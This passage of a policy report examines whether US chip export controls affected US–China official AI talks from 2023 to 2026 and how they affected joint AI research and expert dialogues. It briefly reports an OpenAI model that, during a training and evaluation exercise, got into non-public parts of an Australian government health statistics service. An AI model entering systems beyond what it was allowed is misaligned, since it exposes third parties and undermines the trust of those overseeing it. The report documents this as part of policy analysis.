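| May 2025 | End of plans to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule | Looser | None |
| Jul 2025 | Return of H20 sales | Looser | None |
| 30 Sep 2025 | Controls reach affiliates of listed companies | Tighter | None |
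| 10 Nov 2025 | Suspension of the affiliates rule | Looser | Quiet discussions about an emergency channel (spring 2026) |
| 15 Jan 2026 | Case-by-case review for the H200 | Looser | Trump and Xi agree in Beijing to start an AI dialogue (May) |
| Jun 2026 | Commerce Department holds back more than a hundred additions to the Entity List | Looser, by inaction | Talks in New York, then agreement in Washington on a dialogue and an incident channel (Sep); Shenzhen meeting (Nov) |
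| 16 Nov 2026 | Limits on remote access to chips | Tighter | Trump and Xi meet in Shenzhen three days later; the six months run to May 2027 |

Linkage fits this record poorly. The first agreement to hold AI talks came a month after a major tightening, and the two relaxations in mid-2025 led to no talks. The 2026 rows seem to fit linkage better, since Washington eased its policy on the H200 in January and the presidents agreed on a dialogue four months later.

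The six changes between December 2024 and September 2025 all fall within one long break in the talks, so their rows are closer to one observation than to six. The result also depends on the six-month window. The Geneva talks fall inside it if the window opens on 17 November 2023, when the second round of controls took effect. The Beijing summit came four days too late to count for the suspension of the affiliates rule.

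### From Bletchley to Geneva

In November 2023 both countries signed the Bletchley Declaration, which *U.S. and China Seek AI Agreement* describes as a commitment to reduce risks in areas such as cybersecurity and biotechnology. Two weeks later President Biden and Xi Jinping met in Woodside, California. According to *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk*, Xi and his foreign minister, Wang Yi, seemed convinced that the two countries needed a hotline for AI emergencies. The new chip controls took effect two days after the meeting.

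The US and Chinese governments held their first talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. About nine officials from each side met for seven hours, The Japan Times (2024) reported. Yang Tao, head of the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese delegation. Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, names Seth Center of the State Department and Tarun Chhabra of the White House as Yang's American counterparts.

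Before the talks, US officials said that Washington's policies would not be up for negotiation, according to TechCentral's *US, China to discuss AI risks amid nuclear war fears* (2024). Four people who attended later said that the Chinese delegation dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and quickly turned to export controls. The choice of delegates made this likely, because Beijing put its America department in charge and gave a supporting role to the agencies that normally handle AI governance, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. It compares the talks to earlier ones on climate, which China also used to steady the wider relationship.

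The two governments published separate summaries instead of a joint statement, and made no plan to work together. In its summary, the United States called the talks "candid and constructive" and raised the misuse of AI, "including by the PRC" (Keaten and Chan, *In first AI dialogue, U.S. cites 'misuse' of AI by China*, 2024). In its own, China set out its "solemn position" on American "restrictions and repression" and asked for the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI (CGTN, *China, U.S. hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI*, 2024).

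The protest in Geneva is the clearest case of Beijing bringing chips into official AI talks. *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (Singer, 2026) reports that Washington also turned down a trade of chips for safety commitments that year. But protesting chip policy is weaker than making it a condition for talks. China sent its delegation seven months after a major tightening, and both governments said they would carry out what their presidents had agreed. RSIS (2024), a school of international studies in Singapore, concluded at the time that governments cannot fully separate AI talks from the general state of their relations. The events of 2024 support that claim better than the stronger claim that the talks depended on chip policy.

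### The nuclear statement and the break

On 16 November 2024 Biden and Xi met again in Lima and affirmed that humans must keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. Sullivan writes that this short statement took more than a year to negotiate. One difficulty was that Russia had opposed similar wording in multilateral bodies, so agreeing would put some distance between Beijing and Moscow.

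The length of that negotiation, and China's agreement to the statement without any known relief on chips, are evidence that Beijing did not tie all AI safety work to export controls. The negotiation must have begun before the second round of chip controls took effect in November 2023. It continued after the Geneva protest and after Beijing suspended separate nuclear arms talks over Taiwan in July 2024. The concession was small, however, since hardly anyone wants a computer to control nuclear weapons.

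Sixteen days later, BIS announced its next round of controls. China responded with its ban on mineral exports, but no AI meeting was scheduled that it could have cancelled. The two governments had agreed on a second session after Geneva, according to an earlier Geopolitechs headline. They did not hold it in the six months before Lima, a period when Washington issued none of the broad rules in the table.

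Most accounts of the break that followed attribute it to Washington. Sullivan said that the incoming Trump team "didn't seem particularly interested" in continuing the dialogue. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* attributes the Geneva channel's failure to survive the change of president to the way it was run. Generalist diplomats and White House staff had managed it, and it was not based in any body with the technical ability and authority to deal with advanced models. Sullivan has an interest in blaming the next administration, but Geopolitechs also describes the US government in this period as lukewarm. If Washington let the talks lapse, linkage cannot explain the break, because linkage means that China withheld them.

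The chip restrictions may also have done harm less directly, because officials who spend their meetings on H20 licences have less time to discuss the risk of losing control of AI. That would be true even if nobody had imposed a condition. Geopolitechs writes that the real bargaining over AI in those months concerned export controls and compute. But nobody who took part has said that chips crowded out safety, and the same officials also had tariffs to argue about.

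The estimated length of the break depends on the events chosen. Eighteen months passed between the Lima statement and the Beijing summit, and exactly two years between the Geneva talks and the summit. Officials held their next round of talks on AI in September 2026, 28 months after Geneva.

### From Mythos to the Washington summit

In spring 2026 Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed the US and Chinese governments. People in industry and government regarded it as an unprecedented weapon for breaking into computer systems. Within weeks American and Chinese officials were quietly exploring an emergency channel, and US officials told the Los Angeles Times that the shared alarm had prompted the effort. On 10 May a senior official said the White House wanted to "open up a conversation" but had not yet decided how formal a channel should be.

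Trump and Xi met in Beijing on 14 May. Trump told Fox News that "we want to have some guardrails" but that it was hard to add them "when we are competing with each other". Bessent was more definite, telling CNBC that the two countries would set up a protocol on good practice to keep the most powerful models away from terrorists and other non-state groups. On 19 May China's foreign ministry confirmed that the presidents had agreed to launch a dialogue between the governments, The Standard reported. The White House had not formally announced it.

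Chip controls were "notably absent" from the summit where China agreed to resume AI security talks, according to MLex's *Xi, Trump sidestep chip curbs while reviving AI security talks* (2026), partly because Beijing was building up its own chip industry and was in less of a hurry for relief. In Geneva two years earlier, the Chinese delegation had spent much of its effort on the controls.

The H200 decision in January may already have given Beijing some of what it wanted, but it is unlikely to have secured a dialogue, because Chinese companies bought few of the chips. In November AsiaOne quoted Bessent on a "paucity of orders" for the H200, which he attributed to China's effort to build its own chips.

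Preparations were slow. In July, Quartz (2026) relayed a Reuters report that Bessent would lead the American side in September at what would be the first official AI dialogue under Trump. China was still consulting internally on which ministry officials would be involved. Both governments kept to the plan through the summer's dispute over distillation.

On Sunday 20 September, Bessent and Trade Representative Jamieson Greer met Vice Premier He Lifeng and trade negotiator Li Chenggang at JPMorgan's headquarters in Manhattan. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the meeting. Bessent proposed that each government tell the other about AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events. Greer said the talks excluded controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment. Li called the talks "not bad". The official Chinese summary listed AI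 among the subjects but did not mention the American proposal.

Five days later, at the end of Xi's state visit to Washington, the White House announced an AI dialogue and a channel for AI incidents. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) adds that the two sides would sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries, and that the presidents extended the trade truce by two months.

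The two governments' texts agree on substance but differ in small ways. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. The White House version says the countries "established" a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and would hold the next exchange "by November 2026". The Chinese version says they agreed to establish an "AI Dialogue" and would hold the exchange "in November 2026". The White House also said the two leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but China's text kept the older term. The difference is mostly vocabulary, but two governments that plan to warn each other about incidents will need a shared definition of the technology involved.

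Greer's remark is direct evidence that Beijing would accept AI talks that left chips out, but it does not prove that Beijing asked for nothing in return. China gained a longer truce during the same visit, and progress towards lower tariffs on about $30 billion of goods in each direction. It may have linked the AI talks to trade instead of chips, although neither government has said so. Li and He are trade negotiators. Washington kept chip controls off the agenda, but it gave some of the same people responsibility for both the controls and the AI talks. Bessent runs the Treasury, which helped to write the next chip rule.

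### Shenzhen, November 2026

According to *US-China AI cooperation and competition*, Bessent told the National Committee on US–China Relations on 10 November that the coming summit would advance the new dialogue, which was meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". On 16 November, the Commerce Department announced its remote-access rule.

China's commerce ministry objected the next day, saying that Washington was departing from the consensus the two presidents had reached, according to Global Times. If China later wanted to leave the dialogue, this wording would let it treat the rule as a breach of the bargain that produced the dialogue. China showed no wish to leave that week. Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that Xi met Trump at the airport, a courtesy he had not shown any foreign leader since taking power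 in 2012. On 19 November, the day the rule took effect, the two presidents talked for about an hour.

Accounts of what the two presidents agreed on AI differ more than the September texts did. Bessent said both wanted humans "always" to be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. Later in the same interview, he said only that neither side should launch a "major military operation" without human involvement. Unlike the first version, this might not cover a ship's defences that fire on incoming missiles automatically. In the official Chinese account, carried by Xiong (2026) in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, Xi called on both countries to guard against AI's security risks and keep the technology under human control, and Trump proposed cooperation on "farm products, energy and super intelligence". That account does not mention a military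 agreement.

The two accounts are compatible, because Xi's general principle covers Bessent's specific case. But in Lima both countries had committed to a sentence about nuclear weapons that their diplomats had negotiated for more than a year. No agreed wording of the Shenzhen commitment is public, and neither side has explained how it would work, as Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. It is safer to treat the commitment as a shared statement of intent, reported by one side.

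It is also unclear whether the dialogue session planned for November took place. On 17 November the governments had still not announced a separate date, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Neither Bessent's interview nor the Chinese account of Shenzhen describes a separate session. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) had said the "next round" would take place that month, which suggests that Beijing counted the September talks as the first. Either government could count the presidents' conversation as the November round, but it lasted an hour and also covered trade, Taiwan and Iran, which left little time for the exchange on testing models that Bessent had described. If officials did not meet separately, the new dialogue missed its first planned session, but that would not show that the chip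 rule was the cause, because the governments had not set a date before the rule appeared.

### What the incident channel lacks

Neither government has said publicly who will staff the channel, which incidents call for an alert, or what a country that receives one must do. According to EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche warns in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared criteria, one country could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

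Bessent's proposal covered incidents serious enough to be national security events, a threshold that is difficult to apply. In June 2026 an OpenAI model in a training and evaluation exercise got into non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service. OpenAI found no evidence that patient records were affected. If the service had been Chinese, an intrusion with no known harm might have fallen below the threshold for Washington to report it, but Chinese security officials who found an American model on a government server could easily have disagreed.

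OpenAI would probably know first, so the speed of a warning would depend on how quickly it told the US government. Stanciuc cites a Nikkei report that the American side also meant to ask laboratories in both countries to share information about threats. No announced agreement includes this.

Logogram's *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, written before the channel existed, proposes building it around speed, expertise, protocols and resilience. Older hotlines lack this expertise. Washington and Beijing announced a telephone link between their presidents in 1998 and agreed on one between their defence ministries in 2008, according to War on the Rocks. An officer on the defence line can report a collision at sea, but may not be able to judge whether thousands of strange login attempts come from a runaway model or a deliberate operation. An alternative, published in Lawfare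 in June 2024, was for the two governments to agree explicitly to discuss AI incidents on the existing hotlines. This would be faster to set up but would not supply the missing expertise.

These omissions make the channel weaker evidence against linkage, because China gave up very little by agreeing to it. Asia Society warns that approval from leaders, without officials and procedures to support it, "produces a channel, not a process likely to endure". If Beijing accepts a detailed protocol while the controls remain, that will be much better evidence against linkage than the September announcement.

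### Why the talks stopped and resumed

The change of US president is the best-documented cause of the break, and it explains why the dialogue was inactive in 2025, both when Washington was tightening its chip controls and when it was loosening them. It explains the revival less well, because Trump both let the dialogue lapse and restored it. The midterm elections of November 2026, in which Trump's party lost control of Congress, came too late to have caused the agreement made in September.

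China has suspended other talks over Taiwan, but it has still discussed AI with the United States despite disputes over the island. Beijing agreed to the Lima statement four months after suspending the nuclear arms talks, and in 2026 it complained about Taiwan and discussed AI at the same summits. Xi's warnings about Taiwan in May were largely consistent with earlier Chinese statements, according to CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China* (2026). In Shenzhen, Xi said that Washington should avoid "major setbacks" over Taiwan, so a new crisis there could still end the AI talks.

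The trade truce of November 2025 explains why the presidents kept meeting. They planned four meetings for 2026 and needed something to announce, and an AI dialogue costs neither side any tariff revenue. CSIS also thinks Beijing hoped to extend the truce and avoid new American tariffs and export controls. If so, the threat of further restrictions may have helped persuade China to talk, which is the opposite of what linkage predicts. But the truce does not explain the timing, because officials began exploring an AI channel only about five months after it started.

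Rare earths make the 2026 rows of the table harder to interpret. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025) said that China would "effectively eliminate" its controls on these metals, but in September 2026 Washington was still asking for shipments to return to "appropriate levels". China's suspension of its broadest controls was due to expire on 10 November. An American government that needs rare earths has a reason to loosen chip controls and a separate reason to keep its summits friendly. The looser policies and the talks would then have coincided even if neither caused the other, and the rows that seem to support linkage best would be much weaker evidence for it.

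Mythos is the explanation that best fits the date of the revival, and officials named it as the reason at the time. Concern had also grown in China. Sullivan said that Beijing's "level of urgency" had risen since 2024. Singer reports that Shanghai AI Lab had built its own tests for extreme risks, and that an Anthropic co-founder called the results similar to his own company's.

Mythos may have brought Beijing back to the talks because it raised fears of AI accidents, because it showed the American lead, or both. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department under Biden and took part in the Geneva talks, said that many Chinese technologists were impressed "to the point of despair", and that the heads of leading Chinese laboratories had complained of a shortage of compute even before Mythos appeared. If Beijing returned because it had fallen behind, the chip controls that kept it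 short of compute may have helped to revive the talks, as Bessent implied in his remark about the American lead, whereas chip policy had little to do with a return driven by fear of accidents. Chinese officials have not said in public which motive mattered more.

On this evidence, the change of president in 2025 probably ended the talks and Mythos restarted them, while the trade truce led to the meetings at which the two presidents could agree. Changes in chip policy explain less of the timing than any of these. AI talks would also have given Beijing little leverage in 2025, because Washington did not much want them. Beijing instead used its control of minerals that American factories needed. Now that Bessent is promoting the dialogue as an achievement, a threat to suspend it would put more pressure on Washington.

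### How much so few events can show

China does not always refuse AI talks after a new chip rule, since it agreed to them at Woodside. It also does not always demand relief from the controls first, since it agreed to the Lima statement without that relief.

A weaker claim, that each new rule makes a suspension somewhat more likely, is almost impossible to test. Only two tightenings gave Beijing a good opportunity to suspend AI talks: October 2023, when the presidents were about to meet, and November 2026, when a dialogue session was due. If p is the chance that Beijing suspends talks after a tightening, and the cases are independent, the chance of seeing no suspension in n cases is (1 − p)^n. Even if p were one half, there would be a 25% chance of no suspension in either case. At the usual 5% significance level, two cases without a suspension rule out only values of p above about 78%. Ruling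 out values above 20% would take 14 such cases. Washington has made seven of the tightenings in the table in just over four years, so 14 would take about eight years, provided that talks were under way each time.

November 2026 was also an easy test of whether talks would survive a new chip rule. China was hosting the Asia-Pacific summit, and Xi would have embarrassed himself by cancelling a meeting with the most important guest. The rule had also been public for only three days, and Chinese ministries usually take longer than that to choose a response.

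Meeting dates are also weak evidence of what was discussed. China could attend every session but send diplomats with no authority to discuss how its laboratories test their models, much as it did in Geneva. A count of meetings would then show no effect from the restrictions, even if they had removed most of the talks' value. An observer could also underrate a meeting, since a dull session on definitions may lead to a useful protocol.

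The next few months will be a harder test. Trump and Xi are due to meet at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, and the trade truce expires on 10 January 2027. The remote-access rule's grace period for existing data centres ends in mid-February, so the rule will begin to reduce Chinese companies' access to computing power at about the time the dialogue should be settling its procedures. If Beijing then postpones a session and cites the rule, that will be the first clear case of linkage in the official AI talks.

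## Joint research and unofficial dialogues on AI safety

American and Chinese officials have held only a few talks on AI, but researchers in the two countries often work together. They co-wrote more than 46,000 AI papers in a decade, more than any other pair of countries, according to The National's *How US and China collaborate on AI despite rivalry* (2025). China is also the strongest partner of AI researchers in Britain and the European Union, according to Ellis's *New report shows China dominates in AI research* (2025).

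Most joint US–China AI papers have little to do with safety. But a decline in joint research would leave each country's scientists knowing less about the other's AI. A decline like this is easier to study than a change in diplomacy, because databases record millions of papers and where their authors work.

Analysts disagree about whether US and Chinese research is separating. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project at Georgetown University, found that joint AI research was still growing in 2021. *An analysis of 5,290 AI research papers at NeurIPS*, by Knight for WIRED, found slightly more joint papers at this leading AI conference than the year before. In contrast, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Science and Public Policy*, describe a growing split in global research since 2022. *Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research* (Gallo, Di Clemente and Lengyel,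 2026) describes the two countries as moving apart since the 2000s.

Two other studies extend beyond AI. *US and Chinese tech research is decoupling*, from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a think tank, covers technologies from robotics to nanomaterials. *China-U.S. Science Collaborations Are Declining, Slowing Key Research*, in Scientific American, reports an analysis of all fields by the China team of the publisher Springer Nature.

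| Study | Papers examined | Measure | Result for US–China work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | Papers accepted at NeurIPS, 2024 and 2025 | Count and share | 134 of 4,497, then 141 of 5,290 |
| ETO | AI papers, 2020 and 2021 | Count | Up about 3% |
| Zhang and colleagues | 1.4 million AI papers, 2000–2025 | Shape of the collaboration network | Peak in 2017–2021, then "strategic bifurcation" |
| Gallo and colleagues | About 2 million AI papers, 1990–2021 | Count compared with a prediction | Count up, but further and further below the prediction |
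| ASPI | More than 7 million papers on 74 technologies, 2005–2024 | Weighted count and intensity | Peak in 2019, then a fall |
| Scientific American | Papers in all fields, 2013–2023 | Share of China's papers | Down since 2017 |

### Counts, shares and intensity

The number of joint US–China papers at NeurIPS rose by 5%, from 134 to 141, but their share of all accepted papers fell from 3.0% to 2.7% because the total number accepted grew by 18%. If the share had stayed the same, there would have been about 158 joint papers in 2025. KrASIA reported that submissions to the conference had risen by 38% in a year.

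Neither change means much. If a paper had been equally likely to be a joint one in both years, a gap in the shares at least this large would still occur by chance about one time in three. Both conferences also took place after the first broad chip controls of October 2022, so the figures don't allow a comparison with the period before them. They do show that joint work at the top of the field had not collapsed two and three years after the controls. Knight also found Llama, the open model family from the American company Meta, in 106 of the Chinese papers, a form of contact that counting co-authors does not capture.

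Scientific American reports that about 110,000 Chinese papers had a foreign co-author in 2018, or 26.6% of the country's total. By 2023 the share had dropped by about seven percentage points, but China's total output had nearly doubled, so the number of papers with foreign co-authors was well above its 2018 level.

To allow for this growth, ASPI uses a measure called collaboration intensity:

I = C / √(R₁ × R₂)

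C is the number of joint papers, weighted so that a paper counts for less if it also has authors from other countries. R₁ and R₂ are the total research outputs of the two countries. If China's output quadruples while America's doesn't change, joint papers have to double for intensity to stay the same. By this measure, US–China collaboration has fallen back towards its level in 2005, when China produced 13% of the world's research in these technologies, compared with nearly 40% now.

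Gallo and colleagues allow for size in another way. They kept each country's total number of international collaborations roughly fixed and had a computer assign the partners at random, many times over. This gave them an expected number of joint papers for each pair of countries and a standard deviation, the usual spread around it. They then calculated

z = (actual number − expected number) / standard deviation.

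A z of zero means two countries work together about as much as their totals would suggest. For the United States and China, z has been falling since the 2000s, even though the number of joint papers kept rising.

The studies mostly agree about the facts but use different baselines. For AI safety, the number of joint papers indicates how many occasions scientists have to learn from each other. The fraction of Chinese papers with an American co-author is more useful to an American who wants to know what Chinese laboratories are doing, and across science as a whole that fraction has shrunk.

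### A decline that began before the chip controls

Chip controls cannot have caused the initial decline in joint research, which began before they were imposed. Joint research on critical technologies peaked in 2019, and the American share of China's papers in all fields peaked in 2017. In AI, the gap that Gallo and colleagues measured opened long before any of the US restrictions discussed here.

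The controls could still have made matters worse. Zhang and colleagues start their last phase, "strategic bifurcation", in 2022 and conclude that political intervention increasingly shapes who works with whom. But OpenAI also released ChatGPT that year, and China's borders were largely closed for a third year because of the pandemic. Either could have changed research patterns independently of chip policy.

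ETO's result covers the year before the chip controls began, so it cannot be used to defend them either. It does show that US–China research held up better in AI than in most fields. Japanese government analysts found that joint US–China papers across all fields fell by 5% in 2021, while international papers in general rose by 7%. Joint AI papers rose by about 3% that year.

ASPI attributes the decline to policies that Western governments adopted from the late 2010s to protect their research. *The Securitization of Science* (2026) proposes instead that China needs foreign partners less. Between 2018 and 2022, the share of Chinese papers with foreign co-authors fell in all 20 fields examined, by 2.7 percentage points in engineering and 17.3 in psychology. Restrictions aimed at technology should have reduced collaboration in engineering more than in psychology, so this pattern is evidence against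 policy being the main cause of the overall fall.

Growth at home can't explain everything, though, because it should reduce China's work with all countries in roughly the same proportion. In ASPI's data, the share of China's international collaborations that involved Americans fell from nearly half in 2016 to slightly more than a quarter now, and that calculation excludes papers written entirely in China. China sought new partners during these years, and Saudi Arabia rose from 46th place in 2005 to 8th in 2024. Beijing also broadened its legal definition of spying in July 2023, which made some researchers more careful about foreign contacts. Even so, the turn away from the United States in particular began around the time the US government started investigating scientists with ties to China.

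### Joint papers on AI safety

In a separate analysis of safety research, Bucknall and colleagues found that China overtook Britain in 2017 as the largest source of foreign co-authors for American AI safety researchers and still ranked first in 2022. A large majority of American safety papers had no foreign co-author. The series ends in 2022, just as the chip controls began, because the data for the next two years were incomplete.

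In more recent figures, ETO counts 11,829 English-language papers on AI safety with at least one American author between 2019 and 2024, and 6,772 with at least one Chinese author. Both totals include joint papers but don't show how many there were. The American total grew by 66% in those years and the Chinese total by 365%, so the number of joint papers would have had to nearly triple (√(1.66 × 4.65) ≈ 2.8) for intensity to stay level. If it had only doubled, ASPI's method would show a decline despite the increase in joint papers.

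A count for 2023 to 2026 would be the most useful figure to add, though it would still exclude work that companies choose not to publish.

### What investigations did to scientists

In 2018 the US government began two efforts that affected researchers. The Justice Department's China Initiative, which ran until 2022, was meant to stop economic espionage, but many of its cases concerned academics who had failed to disclose Chinese jobs or income. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research, asked universities to look for undisclosed foreign support. By July 2021 the disclosed NIH cases involved 214 scientists, and 90% of the cases were connected to China.

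Economists can estimate the effects of these investigations better than those of chip controls, because they can compare scientists who had ties to China with similar scientists who did not. *The impact of US–China tensions on US science* (Jia, Roberts and colleagues, 2024) compares 35,140 American life scientists who had published with colleagues in China between 2010 and 2014 to 78,086 life scientists who had worked with people in other countries but not in China.

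The method, called difference-in-differences, compares how much each group changed. The papers that a scientist with Chinese partners published in a year before the investigations had received 384 citations on average, compared with 147 for papers from 2019 to 2021. Most of that drop is because newer papers have had less time to collect citations. In the comparison group, the average fell from 114 to 48. The first group therefore kept 38% of its earlier average and the second kept 42%, so citations for the scientists with Chinese partners were about 9% lower than if they had fallen at the same rate as the comparison group's.

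After adjusting for other differences between the groups, Jia and colleagues estimate that citations fell by 10.5%. The number of life-science papers fell by only 2.1%. The gap appeared in 2019, before the pandemic, and was larger in fields that relied more on NIH funding and on Chinese partners. In interviews, several scientists said they had become less willing to start new projects with people in China.

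*Scientific Isolation?* (Aghion, Antonin and colleagues, 2025) compares Chinese researchers who had often worked with Americans and never with Europeans to those who had done the reverse. After 2018, the first group wrote markedly fewer papers with its American partners, and its co-authors were less accomplished on average. Its yearly citations fell by 6% from their earlier level, and its papers in top journals fell by about 9%. Aghion and colleagues estimate that the lost collaborations reduced China's total publications by about 4% and its papers in top journals by about 20%. They note that another study with a similar design found a considerably smaller effect.

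Some evidence also comes from fields closer to AI than the life sciences. *Pivoting as an Adaptive Strategy to Geopolitical Tensions in U.S. Science* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) matched 6,926 American scientists and engineers who had Chinese co-authors with 13,685 whose foreign co-authors were all from other countries. Those with Chinese co-authors later received 17.5% less federal funding a year than the others and were more likely to change topics. By the end of 2021, 92% of them were still publishing, compared with 95% of the others. The departures were concentrated in areas such as engineering and computing.

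These studies measure what happened after Washington began investigating scientists, four years before the first broad chip rule, so none of them measures the effect of chip controls. Researchers under investigation could lose a grant or a job, and in rare cases they faced criminal charges. A rule against selling processors to Chinese companies doesn't penalize anyone for writing an ordinary paper with a colleague in China. Chip controls therefore probably have a smaller effect on joint research than these studies estimate, and it would be a mistake to apply the 10% figure to them.

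Most of the estimates also measure scientists' productivity rather than how much they collaborated. A 2021 survey by Lee and Li, which Aghion and colleagues cite, covers collaboration more directly. Among scientists at top US universities who had recently done research involving China, 16% had unexpectedly ended or suspended a collaboration. The most common reason was a wish to keep their distance because of the China Initiative, given by 61% of those who had ended or suspended one, or about one in ten of all those with recent research involving China.

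Scientists withdraw from work that the law allows, and this carries over to AI safety. In *Geopolitics in the Evaluation of International Scientific Collaboration*, Furnas, Jia and colleagues (2026) tested this by showing 7,154 scientists in the United States a proposal for a government grant. They told the scientists that the proposal had passed peer review, was unclassified and was not subject to export controls. Half the proposals, chosen at random, had a partner in Germany, and the rest had one in China. When the partner was in Germany, 47.5% of the scientists supported funding without extra conditions, compared with 29.7% when the partner was in China.

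Few respondents wanted to refuse outright (4.5% for China and 1.9% for Germany). The rest asked for safeguards, such as checks for military ties. In a separate sample of 1,249 officials and policy experts, unconditional support fell much further, from 68.2% to 27.6%. The gap was similar for batteries, biotechnology and robotics and only slightly smaller for environmental science, which suggests that people were reacting to the country more than to the technology. The experiment measured attitudes at only one time, so it can't show whether chip controls increased this reluctance, but it shows that exempting safety research from the controls would not be enough to make Americans comfortable collaborating with China on it.

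### The Entity List and joint papers

The Entity List is the technology restriction most likely to affect universities. *The impact of Economic Sanctions towards China-US Scientific Collaboration* (Lu and Xiao, 2025) examined more than 360,000 publications from seven Chinese universities that have strong links to the defence industry and were all on the list by the end of 2020. The number of papers these universities published with American co-authors grew from 2007 to 2019 and then fell sharply, while the number with co-authors in other foreign countries kept growing until 2023.

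The contrast makes it unlikely that the pandemic or China's own growth was responsible, since either should have affected work with France as well as with the United States. But it doesn't separate the effect of the list from that of the general worsening in US–China relations, which began at the same time. That would require comparing the seven listed universities with Chinese universities not on the list. Lu and Xiao say they have not yet measured cause and effect.

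There is also reason to doubt that the list alone caused the decline in joint papers. Two of the seven, Beihang University and Northwestern Polytechnical University, had been on it since 2001, according to DXY's *多所中国高校被封杀* (2026), a report from a Chinese platform for medical professionals. If they followed the group's trend, they wrote more and more papers with Americans for over a decade after BIS listed them. The legal restriction was old by 2019, but American universities and scientists had become more nervous about it, and consular officers more readily refused visas to people from these institutions.

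US export rules do not cover published basic research, so BIS cannot use the Entity List to forbid co-authorship, as Hu (2026) points out in *正听丨NSF涉华实体禁令严重损害中美科技合作*, a commentary in China's state-run Science and Technology Daily. Hu was objecting to a new US National Science Foundation (NSF) policy that would remove much of this freedom to co-author. NSF announced it on 8 July 2026 in a letter, *Prohibition on Collaborations with Restricted Entities*. According to an Ohio State University notice to its researchers, the policy will bar NSF money from supporting work with organisations on any of 12 US government lists. It will also bar senior members of a funded project from holding a post at a listed organisation or accepting research support from one. NSF planned to apply the policy in the fiscal year that began in October 2026.

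Such a rule ties scientific contact much more closely to chip policy. If BIS lists a Chinese institute because of the chips it buys, that institute also loses its NSF-funded partners, even for a paper on how to stop AI systems from deceiving people. Before, a nervous university might have advised against the project but could still have allowed it. According to Hu, NSF provides about a quarter of the federal money for basic research at American universities. Hu expects the policy to scare people away from unlisted partners too, a prediction that the studies of the China Initiative support.

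Sources disagree on how many institutions the NSF ban covers. SEJ's *New NSF Policy Would Ban Most Collaborations With Chinese Scientists* quotes the journal *Science* as saying that the ban extends to nearly all Chinese research institutions. DXY checked the public lists in mid-July and did not find Tsinghua, Peking, Fudan, Shanghai Jiao Tong or Zhejiang universities under their own names. Two weeks later, China Daily's *Pentagon list threatens US science edge* (2026) reported that the Defense Department had extended its research blacklist to some of China's most prominent universities. The NSF ban relies partly on Defense Department lists, so it may grow without a further decision by NSF.

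Tsinghua published 588 of the AI safety papers that ETO counted, more than any other institution except Carnegie Mellon University, and in 2025 it was the most common affiliation among authors at NeurIPS. Barring NSF-funded scientists from working with Tsinghua would probably reduce joint safety research more than barring them from working with all seven universities that Lu and Xiao studied.

### Dialogues that continued

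While joint research came under pressure, a few experts kept meeting. *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (China Focus, 2026), a prize essay by Yaqi Li, argues that their cooperation grew stronger at a time when the governments had stopped working together.

The oldest of these channels connects the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, with the Tsinghua centre where Fu Ying and Xiao work. It began in October 2019 and has held twelve rounds, with delegations of nearly 40 experts, through a pandemic, a trade war and two changes of US president. Two private foundations fund it. Its main product is a glossary, published in August 2024 and updated in January 2026, that sets American and Chinese definitions of AI terms in national security side by side. A reader in Washington can use it to look up what a Chinese official is likely to mean by a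 word. The participants did not try to agree on one meaning for each term, which might have taken a very long time.

The International Dialogues on AI Safety deal with more technical questions. The Safe AI Forum, an American non-profit, has convened five of them since October 2023, in Britain, China and Italy. In Beijing in March 2024, scientists from both countries agreed on five "red lines" that AI should not cross, including copying itself without human involvement and being used to develop weapons. Chatham House's *Where scientists can move the needle on global AI safety collaboration* (2024) cites the meeting as evidence that scientists can keep talking despite political rivalry. A session in Shanghai in July 2025 discussed the risk that AI systems will deceive their users. Its participants included Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, both winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour.

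The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities came out of a conference that Singapore's government hosted in April 2025. It sets out which problems in safety research most need work, and 88 people from 11 countries, including Chinese researchers, signed it. Smaller exchanges have continued since. In March 2026, researchers from the Safe AI Forum met Chinese scholars at Fudan University in Shanghai to compare how the United States and China regulate the most advanced models.

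This record is good evidence that chip controls do not stop experts from meeting, but weaker evidence for Li's claim that cooperation "intensified". The International Dialogues began only in 2023, a year after the controls, so they cannot be compared with an earlier period. Interest in AI safety also rose everywhere after ChatGPT. Without the restrictions, the meetings might have grown even faster or included more people from Chinese companies, which were absent from the Singapore meeting Triolo described.

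The dialogues also avoided the pressures that joint research faced. They need no chips or federal grants, and their delegates are mostly senior people whose institutions expect them to travel. A doctoral student in Texas who wants to write a paper with someone in Harbin has none of these advantages. A dialogue among forty experts can clarify a definition, but it can't replace thousands of co-authors who know from daily work how the other side's models behave.

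### From the dialogues to policy

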